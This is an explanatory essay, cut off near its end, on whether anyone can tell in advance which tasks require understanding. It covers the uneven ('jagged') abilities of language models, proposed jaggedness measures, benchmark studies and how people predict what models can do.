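# Can we tell in advance which tasks require understanding? The question for AI systems with uneven abilities

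## What it means for a task to require understanding

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce more text. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes get schoolchildren's arithmetic problems wrong. Researchers call a pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged" when it differs this much from that of humans.

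People normally judge what a task demands by asking what a person would need to do it, and they can safely assume that a person who can prove a hard theorem can also manage fractions. The same assumption is unsafe for a language model, because its abilities are uneven. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks a machine could do only if it understood something. Whether anyone can predict which tasks it will do well is a separate question.

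### How developers make and test a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings called parameters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, had about 175 billion. They feed the network passages of text with the last word missing, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program identifies which parameters contributed to the error and adjusts them to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this on an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and transcripts, in a stage called pre-training.

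The result continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Human workers then compare several replies to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers train the model towards the preferred replies. Another kind of training uses problems whose answers a machine can check. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, explains in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so the system can grade its own attempts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the usual procedure in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025): the model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, the solution gets a grade, and that grade serves as the training signal for every step.

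Developers measure the outcome with benchmarks, which are collections of test items, with a rule for scoring the answers, meant to measure some ability. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, contains over eight thousand elementary-school math word problems. Others have more ambitious names, such as "general language understanding" or "reading comprehension". In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) point out that these names rest on the assumption that no person or machine could do well on the items without humanlike understanding, which they say is "not necessarily" true.

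### The claim and its quantifier

To see what the assumption amounts to, it helps to write it out. A task, for this purpose, is a set of possible inputs, a rule for scoring the outputs, and a distribution from which the testers draw their items. Then:

> A task requires understanding, for systems of kind K and at standard S, if every feasible system of kind K that does the task to standard S understands the task's subject matter.

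A task requires understanding if every feasible system that can do it understands. No number of successful systems that understand can prove this, because one feasible system that does the task without understanding would refute it. For example, even if everyone who passes a reading test understands what they read, it doesn't follow that a program that passes must understand it too.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a refutation of this sort. Each item in a benchmark called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives an argument and two statements, and the system must pick the statement that is consistent with the argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a language model from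 Google, scored close to human level. Researchers then discovered that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. It had been using a shortcut, a way of getting the scored answers right without the knowledge or reasoning that the test was meant to measure. The original items therefore did not require programs to understand arguments, even if they required people to.

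The kind of system matters as much as the quantifier, as long division shows. To divide 7,452 by 36 on paper, a pupil finds that 36 goes into 74 twice with 2 left over, brings down the 5, writes a zero because 36 does not go into 25, brings down the 2, and finds that 36 goes into 252 exactly seven times. The answer is 207. A pupil who has learnt the steps as a drill and lost track of place value may well leave out the zero and write 27. Suppose the standard is to get nearly all of a long run of unfamiliar divisions right. If a child meets it, a teacher has fair grounds to think that the child understands something about numbers, because no child can memorise the answers and a drill with no grasp of its point tends to go wrong somewhere. A pocket calculator meets a much higher standard, but hardly anyone would say that it understands division.

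So for schoolchildren with pencil and paper, the claim that long division requires understanding is at least plausible. For programs it is false, since a calculator runs one. It is false also for physical devices in general, a kind that takes in the calculator and the child alike. Adding systems to the kind can only make the claim harder to satisfy. Raising the standard works the other way, because fewer systems pass and there are fewer candidates for a counterexample. (Raise it so far that no feasible system passes and the claim becomes true, but trivially so.)

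Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), wrote that a language model of that time could explain how to do long division without being able to do it. Teachers more often worry about the reverse, a pupil who gets the right answer but cannot explain why.

The word "feasible" restricts the claim to systems that someone could build and run. This restriction matters most when philosophers use imaginary devices, such as John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

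### Three families of views on what understanding is

The definition leaves "understands" undefined. "There's definitely no consensus" on what it means, the researcher Keyon Vafa said in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025). Most views belong to one of three families, whose proponents disagree about which tasks require understanding even when they agree about every score.

On one view, understanding something means answering questions about it correctly, whatever form the questions take. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework based on this view, which users can adapt to different subjects by changing the questions, answers and explanations. Rapaport (2026) makes a related claim about intelligence, that what it "really is" matters less than whether we consider a language model to have it.

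A typical test changes something that should make no difference. Mitchell cites a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis does not affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. On a performance view, this result counts against the models' understanding of such problems, but it is hard to say how much, because people are unreliable too. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in October 2026 about the false statements that models invent. He said they do not prove a lack of understanding, because people also reconstruct memories and confabulate about things they believe they know.

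This family is attractive because anyone can run the test, but it has two difficulties. First, a task with enough variations requires understanding by definition, so the argument becomes one about which variations to include. Second, a calculator handles every variation of a division, so a defender must either demand more, such as explanations or knowing when to divide, or accept that the calculator understands. Marcus argues in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does* that similar outputs do not show that two systems reached them by similar means. His immediate subject is consciousness, but the objection also applies to this whole approach to understanding.

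One view is that understanding requires an internal model that tracks the subject, and Mitchell and Krakauer lean towards it. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and events that include knowledge of what causes what. These models let people generalise from little data and reason about what would have happened if things had been different. LeCun gives a more exact version, a "world model" that takes the state of the world at one moment and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow.

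Here the claim that a task requires understanding is substantive, because it means that no feasible system could do the task without a model of this sort. Sutskever has made a claim of this form about next-word prediction. According to Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, he argues that predicting words well requires an understanding of the world, and that a network trained to do it is therefore "learning a world model" of people, their hopes and their motivations. The argument has some merit, since a system that had learned nothing about grades and fairness would have a harder time with the sentence about the professor. But Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that a large enough store of statistical correlations could give near-perfect performance on any test without humanlike understanding. The two sides disagree about whether this is feasible, and neither has a proof. Test scores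 alone cannot settle this, which is one reason some researchers look for such models inside the network.

Fluid simulators are an awkward case for this family of views. LeCun asks whether a program that simulates fluid flow understands physics better than we do, and notes that its algorithm is based on equations people devised. The simulator has an accurate model of its subject, so anyone who denies that it understands must require something more, perhaps that it can apply the model flexibly elsewhere or that it found the model itself.

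The third position is that meaning is grounded in experience. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate it with the word "tickle". They say that understanding the word means connecting it with a bodily sensation, whereas a language model can only connect it with other words. The philosopher Cheryl Chen made a similar point to Harvard University about the sentence "It's raining", which we take to come from somebody who has felt rain. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) dispute the premises of the rival view. They argue that claims about models' linguistic abilities assume that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that the data capture all of it.

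If this view is right and a system trained only on text can never understand, then by the definition any task it does well does not require understanding, at least for a kind of system that includes it. No score could then be evidence that the model understands. Opponents deny that training on text alone rules out understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer report an argument that meaning comes from "conceptual role", roughly the part a concept plays among other concepts, and that language models plausibly capture much of it.

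Experts split almost evenly on a version of the question in a 2022 survey, even though its wording was lenient. Of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

The best-known people on each side hold more qualified positions than their slogans suggest. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports that Hinton's answer to whether language models truly understand is a firm yes. Yet Sutskever, who also credits the models with a grasp of the world, says that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". On the other side, Browning and LeCun grant the models "some genuine understanding", but they call it shallow, like that of a student who has picked up a professor's jargon, and think that no amount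 of text will deepen it. LeCun remains critical. He told an audience in April 2026 that systems which manipulate language fool us into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. His doubt is about systems that learn from language alone, a description that fits today's chatbots less well than it fit GPT-3 because of their later training.

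### Two questions, and what "in advance" means

Whether success at a task would show understanding and whether a system will succeed at it are different questions, though they are easily confused. Anyone can predict that a calculator will divide correctly tomorrow without believing that it understands division. A theory of understanding might also be correct and still fail to predict which tasks a given model will get wrong.

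We predict what people can do partly from what we think they understand, and we are usually right, because in people one skill is a fair guide to similar skills. Mitchell denies that this holds for AI. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and memorises the techniques; the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that AI models are like the first student, only more so. We could not tell the two students apart from contest results alone, but the difference matters when deciding what else to trust them with.

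Both questions are about what anyone can know in advance, before any system of the relevant kind has done the task. A forecaster may use what is known about how such systems work, how developers train them and how they have done on other tasks, but not their success on the task itself.

The question is limited to claims made in advance because claims made afterwards are too easy. Once a machine has succeeded, one person can say that the task never required understanding and another that the machine evidently understands, and the score is compatible with both. Claims made beforehand can fail, and some have. LeCun recalls that in the science fiction of Isaac Asimov's day, the way to test a robot's intelligence was to ask it to solve an integral symbolically, which is hard for people but turned out not to be very hard for computers. Browning and LeCun mention more recent tests of common sense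 in language, which were supposed to be beatable only by a machine that thinks in the full human sense. Language models beat many of them and, according to Browning and LeCun, still produced blatant nonsense.

What counts as "in advance" also depends on the kind of system. If someone predicted, before any language model could do long division, that one would learn to do it, or that it would first have to understand numbers, they made that prediction in advance, even though calculators had been dividing for decades.

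## How uneven the abilities of language models are, and how this is measured

Complaints about the uneven abilities of AI systems are older than language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. GPT-3 was similarly uneven in 2020, when it handled complex language tasks but could not reliably do simple arithmetic.

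Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" in a working paper of September 2023 and used it again in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Their "frontier" separates tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it makes their work worse, and tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, applied the word to the models themselves and wrote of "jagged intelligence". He later described them as at once "a genius polymath and a confused and cognitively challenged grade schooler". How much a model helps people is different from how capable it is, because a person can do badly with a capable model, or do well with a poor one by catching its mistakes.

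### The experiment with consultants

The frontier paper reports an experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It appeared in Organization Science in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so the results describe a system several generations old.

Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. About half (385) developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas for an underserved market, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a business case.

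GPT-4 helped consultants a great deal with the shoe assignment. Human graders gave an average score out of 10 of 4.4 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those with both GPT-4 and the prompting materials. Consultants without AI finished 82% of the tasks, compared with 91% and 93% in the two AI groups. Both AI groups also worked roughly a quarter faster.

In the business case, consultants had to use financial data and interviews with company insiders to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth, and only one answer was right. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found it, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting materials. On average, the two AI groups scored about 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. The materials may have lowered accuracy, but the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly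 significant. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

How the researchers found a task outside the frontier matters as much as the result. They wanted one that consultants would do well but that GPT-4 could not do if someone simply pasted in the instructions. They started from the cases the firm uses in job interviews and built one in which the spreadsheet looked complete but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. They tested and revised it several times until they were satisfied that it was outside the frontier.

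Dell'Acqua and colleagues had an idea of what would make GPT-4 fail, but they confirmed it by testing GPT-4, so they did not predict the failure in advance. They picked this case because the model failed at it, so it cannot show how common such cases are. They acknowledge that having only one task outside the frontier is a limitation. Their preregistration covered their methods but included neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. The claim that the two sets of tasks were similarly complex also depends on the designers' judgement, because a mark out of 10 for a shoe and a right or wrong answer about a brand have no common scale.

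### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose such a scale. They compare the model with people on every task and express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's own scores are spread:

> z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

A model that does as well as the average person gets 0. On tasks that people can barely do, z could become enormous and swamp everything else, so they clip it: with a limit of 3, any value above 3 counts as 3 and any value below −3 counts as −3. The list of clipped values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

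> J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped values. J is 0 for any model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task. People's abilities are uneven too, but the baseline already accounts for that.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 13.20 on AIME, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z of −1.02. The average of the two z values is 0.49, and each lies 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the model's successor, had z values of 2.29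 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91, so its abilities are less uneven by this measure.

The paper offers this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few for it to be more than that. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values, so the change in J reflects only the puzzle score catching up with the maths score, not any other ability. Some of this catching up was unavoidable, because a perfect AIME score gives a z of only 2.50, which left Gemini 3 Pro little room to improve at maths and plenty at puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because a perfect puzzle score gives a z of only 1.57.

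The choice of human baseline also affects J. The paper compares the models with experts in maths but with ordinary people on the puzzles. If the baseline were ordinary adults for both, the two models would probably reach the limit of 3 in maths, because most adults would solve very few AIME problems. Their J would then rise to 2.01 and 1.26.

Adding a task can even reverse the trend. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether models can read analogue clocks. People score 90.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 28.9%. The leaderboard gives no standard deviation for people, but if it were 20 points, both models would get the minimum score of −3. With clocks as a third task, Gemini 3 Pro would then be rated more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it did better on all three tests.

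| Tasks and baseline | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (experts) and puzzles (ordinary people), as published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Maths and puzzles, both against ordinary people (maths assumed to reach the limit) | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| The published pair plus clock reading (standard deviation assumed) | 2.05 | 2.19 |

A real index would need a principled list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss three possible sources. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have only ten to twenty headings, but nobody has shown that a model's scores on these abilities predict how well it does practical work, and a list made for humans may leave out abilities that only machines have. Lists of practical skills mean more to users but can be too long to manage, and one European list has about 14,000 skills. A list based on what people use AI for would suit policymakers, but it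 would always lag behind current use.

They want the measurement mainly for safety. A model that is excellent at coding or science but has little grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But a very uneven system may also be less able to act on its own, because it needs people to fill its gaps. They suggest watching the "floor", the level that a model reaches across all its abilities, as an early warning, because complex attacks rarely depend on one skill. However, someone who watches only the floor could miss a sudden jump in a single ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A related risk is that an excellent answer in one area may lead users to trust the model in another.

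These are hypotheses, and the paper calls for research to test them. They support publishing a model's whole profile more than publishing J, because J is the same for a model that is strong in persuasion and weak in factual accuracy as for one with those strengths reversed, though the first is surely more worrying.

### Scores that rise and fall together

Despite this unevenness, models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on many others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed benchmark scores and found a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of the difference between models on many tests. Psychologists find something similar in people's test scores.

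The same tendency appears even in work that stresses unevenness. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities in four groups: metacognition (judging one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The items are fairly ordinary despite these ambitious names. In one, the model answers a question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. Li and colleagues point out that models differ more within each group of abilities (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6 points) than they do overall (6.5 points), and conclude that overall scores hide important gaps.

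But a standard deviation of 6.5 is high for an average of four scores. If scores in the four groups were uncorrelated, a model's strengths in some groups would tend to offset its weaknesses in others, and the standard deviation of the average could be at most 4.8. It is higher because models that do well in one group tend to do well in the others.

Two of the 15 abilities, however, got worse as overall scores rose. One was listing exactly which facts the model had used to solve a problem, and the other was giving the same answer each time to questions such as what its favourite flavour of ice cream is. Li and colleagues also cite two models that users rated almost equally but whose awareness scores differ by 24.2 points. That figure needs checking, because the best and worst overall scores on the full test are only 20.3 points apart.

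Language models can show a general factor and still have jagged profiles, because the general factor comes from comparing models with each other and the jaggedness comes from comparing them with people. If every model were far better than people at maths and far worse at reading clocks, and each new model improved a little at both, the scores would be perfectly correlated and every model would still be jagged. Part of the correlation among real models' scores comes from mixing old and new models, since the newer ones are better at nearly everything.

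The general factor is somewhat useful for prediction. If a new model beats an old one on a dozen benchmarks, we can reasonably expect it to beat the old one on a thirteenth, but we can't infer from this whether it will do as well as a ten-year-old on it.

A model can be further behind the leading models on one task than it is in overall capability. Epoch has a test in which models compare photographs of half-built IKEA furniture with the manual to find mistakes. According to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (September 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about seven months behind the leading models on this test but only about 4.4 months behind in overall capability.

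### Which gaps have closed

Li and colleagues also gave a shortened AwarenessBench to 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. They report that the range of scores, averaged across abilities, was 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the humans. These ranges measure how much models or groups of people differ from each other, not how jagged any one model's abilities are. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets 18 individual models, some of them small or old, against the averages of three groups of people, and averages vary less than individuals.

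The differences between kinds of ability are better evidence. The weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, while the median model beat the best group by 26.9% on social awareness. Li and colleagues also say that the median model beat people on only one individual ability, which is hard to reconcile with the 26.9% figure. The newest models in the study are from the generation of GPT-5, which was released in 2025, so the study doesn't show whether later models have caught up.

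Reading clocks is the best-known example of an easy task that language models do badly. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that when ClockBench first appeared, people's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would give. The best score later listed on ClockBench was 39.4%, by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering scored only 14.4%. Over a similar period, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to favour human experts, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index.

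That leaderboard stops at Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models are better at interpreting images. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (June 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not, although their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?* quotes Epoch's warning that the test has only 60 photographs, from three pieces of furniture.

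The same GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about pictures and videos that people answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit between parked cars or who in a room has unspoken authority. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports a score of 53.6%, against 93.1% for people. In 94% of the wrong answers, the model had missed something visible, and longer reasoning did not help. A blogger complained in AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* (August 2026) that Fable still could not count fingers. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some older, simpler failures persisted into the summer of 2026.

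Robots provide a more recent but less clear example. In a test in November 2026, nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse and that none put any laundry into a washing machine. Most people can load a washing machine, but few could do it by writing code for a three-fingered hand, so it isn't obvious which human baseline to use. Failures can also come from the control software rather than the model. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, engineers changed only that software, and a version of OpenAI's Astra went from standing bottles upright in five out of ten attempts to doing so in all ten.

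Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, thinks the nature of the gaps has changed. In April 2025, he called the best models a "Jagged AGI", meaning they were superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough that people needed expertise to work out where (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mollick now defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (9 November 2026), he writes that Anthropic's newest model almost meets this definition, and that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

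Mollick, for instance, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed the problems in minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it had not identified any of them itself. He also had it carry out a study of company registrations, and judged the work better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

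This is one user's judgement of work that he commissioned. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it. However, the blogger thezvi found something similar when reviewing a rival model. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

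Failures like these are hard to include in a jaggedness profile. Calculating J requires a score for the model and an average and standard deviation for people, and nobody has these for writing a joyless website or for not knowing when to stop. Testers could ask graders to score such failures, as in the consultants' experiment, but they would first have to decide what counts as a fault. One Useful Thing leaves open whether the problem with the Auden course was a weakness in the model, a poor instruction or just a difference in taste.

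## How well people predict what a model can do

Most people who use a language model never look at its benchmark scores, and there may be no benchmark for the job they have in mind. They ask it a few things and guess from the answers what else it can do. People judge each other's abilities in the same way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about correcting grammar. You assume the friend is also good at constructing sentences, though you have never asked.

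### What people infer from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of inference, which they called the "human generalization function". The function takes one question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the probability a person then gives to the model getting the second question right.

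Researchers collected 18,972 examples by survey. In each, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or left it alone. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. People didn't change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to change them. After training on the survey, BERT could predict from the text of the questions which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time.

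This way of generalising can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a person who sees it do multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. That person may then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

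To see whether this happens with real models, they compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. Their score is:

> score = average of [ y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b) ] ÷ average of [ y + α(1 − y) ]

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the probability the person assigns to a correct answer, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 describes someone who relies on the model whenever they are at least 50% sure it will be correct, and an α of 99 describes someone who must be at least 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 99% (0.392).

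The table does show the reversal, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong, so it is close to people's average doubt about those questions. People therefore gave both models roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that the models in fact failed, with a difference of about one percentage point between the two. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. The calculus example proves that a stronger model can do worse when people use it, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak.

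Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people predict AI performance by assuming that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected predictions about another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

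In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds with feedback, 55% of participants had settled on this policy when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Most of the difference came from people who gave every problem to the humanlike AI.

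According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

A newer experiment complicates this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten diagrams from an AI tool, with errors planted in one, three or five of either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and receive 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the average bid after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) was not statistically significantly different from the average after errors on hard ones (25 cents).

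Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect. They suggest that knowing where a tool fails matters more to people than whether it fails where a human would. Calculators work very differently from us, but we rely on them because we know what they do. In this experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the scale, so the pattern was easy to spot. Real models' errors seldom follow such a clear pattern. The researchers also planted the errors, so the study measures how people react to mistakes and doesn't show where a 2026 model makes them.

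### Whether easy questions are safe

A cautious user might decide to trust a model only with easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that would have worked for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The study used five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities near other cities, answering science questions, and reworking information, such as shifting the times in a conference schedule. Each item had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people whom others would expect to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and unscrambling the sixteen letters of "acknowledgements" about 97.

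These ratings predicted the models' results quite well, with nearly all the models failing more often as difficulty rose. But the models still failed on easy items. Newer models improved mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and none of Meta's LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest items right. Zhou and colleagues concluded that there is "no difficulty range for which errors are improbable". The one near-exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions.

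The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead. People checking the answers reliably caught the errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

Human difficulty predicted success here, but Dreyfuss and Raux found no relation at all. The range of items probably explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' additions use numbers of one to a hundred digits, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems all come from one international school test. A model can do better on tasks that people find much easier, even if it ranks tasks of similar difficulty quite differently from us.

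Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and neither included models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but they call these examples anecdotal. In *SciPredict* (2026), a more recent test, models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, and the experts' ratings were a better guide to accuracy than the models' own. Human judgement of difficulty therefore still has some predictive value, but users cannot infer from this result how easy a question must be before the errors stop.

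### The value of knowing where a tool works

The economist Joshua Gans has tried to work out what this ignorance costs. In the model that Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, sets out, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each has a correct answer, which is a number that wanders at random as one moves along the line. The AI knows the answer at certain scattered points and fills in the gaps between them with straight lines. For a task at distance t from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

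> σ² = t(X − t) ÷ X

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap, and it averages X/6 over the gap. A person gains 1 − σ²/q by relying on the AI and nothing by doing without it, where q is larger when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Users don't know where the known points are, so they can't tell whether their task is near one.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walk across the bridge is on long spans, so the span a walker is on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres over the crossing. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

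Suppose q is 1. The average error is then 6.8 ÷ 6, or 1.13, so anyone who uses the AI for everything loses 0.13 per task and would do better not to use it. A user who can see the pylons can use the AI only on the short spans, where the average error is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. That user gains 0.67 on a fifth of all tasks, or 0.13 per task overall. The same AI is therefore worth having only for someone who knows where it works. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 with the wrong business case were like a user who cannot see the pylons.

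If developers improve the AI by doubling the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the average error falls to 0.57, and even a person who uses the AI for everything gains overall. Failures become smaller but no more evenly spread, because the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and people still spend 80% of their time on them. Gans also argues that when users' tasks differ from each other in many ways, users learn slowly from experience where the weak spots are.

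Gans's model does not fully support his conclusion that benchmarks understate the errors users meet, in the same way that an engineer would mislead by reporting an average span of 5 metres. The conclusion holds if a benchmark gives every gap equal weight. But an actual benchmark averages over questions, and if its questions were spread along the line as users' tasks are, it would give the right figure. Benchmarks mislead in the way Gans describes only if their questions cluster where the AI already knows the answers. That may well be common, but it would have to be shown with evidence about benchmarks. His point about the value of seeing the pylons does not depend on it.

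### Forecasts by experts

People who follow AI closely might be expected to predict its limits better than ordinary users do. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, issued a challenge to name the least impressive thing that AI would not do within two years. This is hard because naming something only just out of reach requires knowing where the limit is, whereas anyone can say that AI will not write a great novel in that time.

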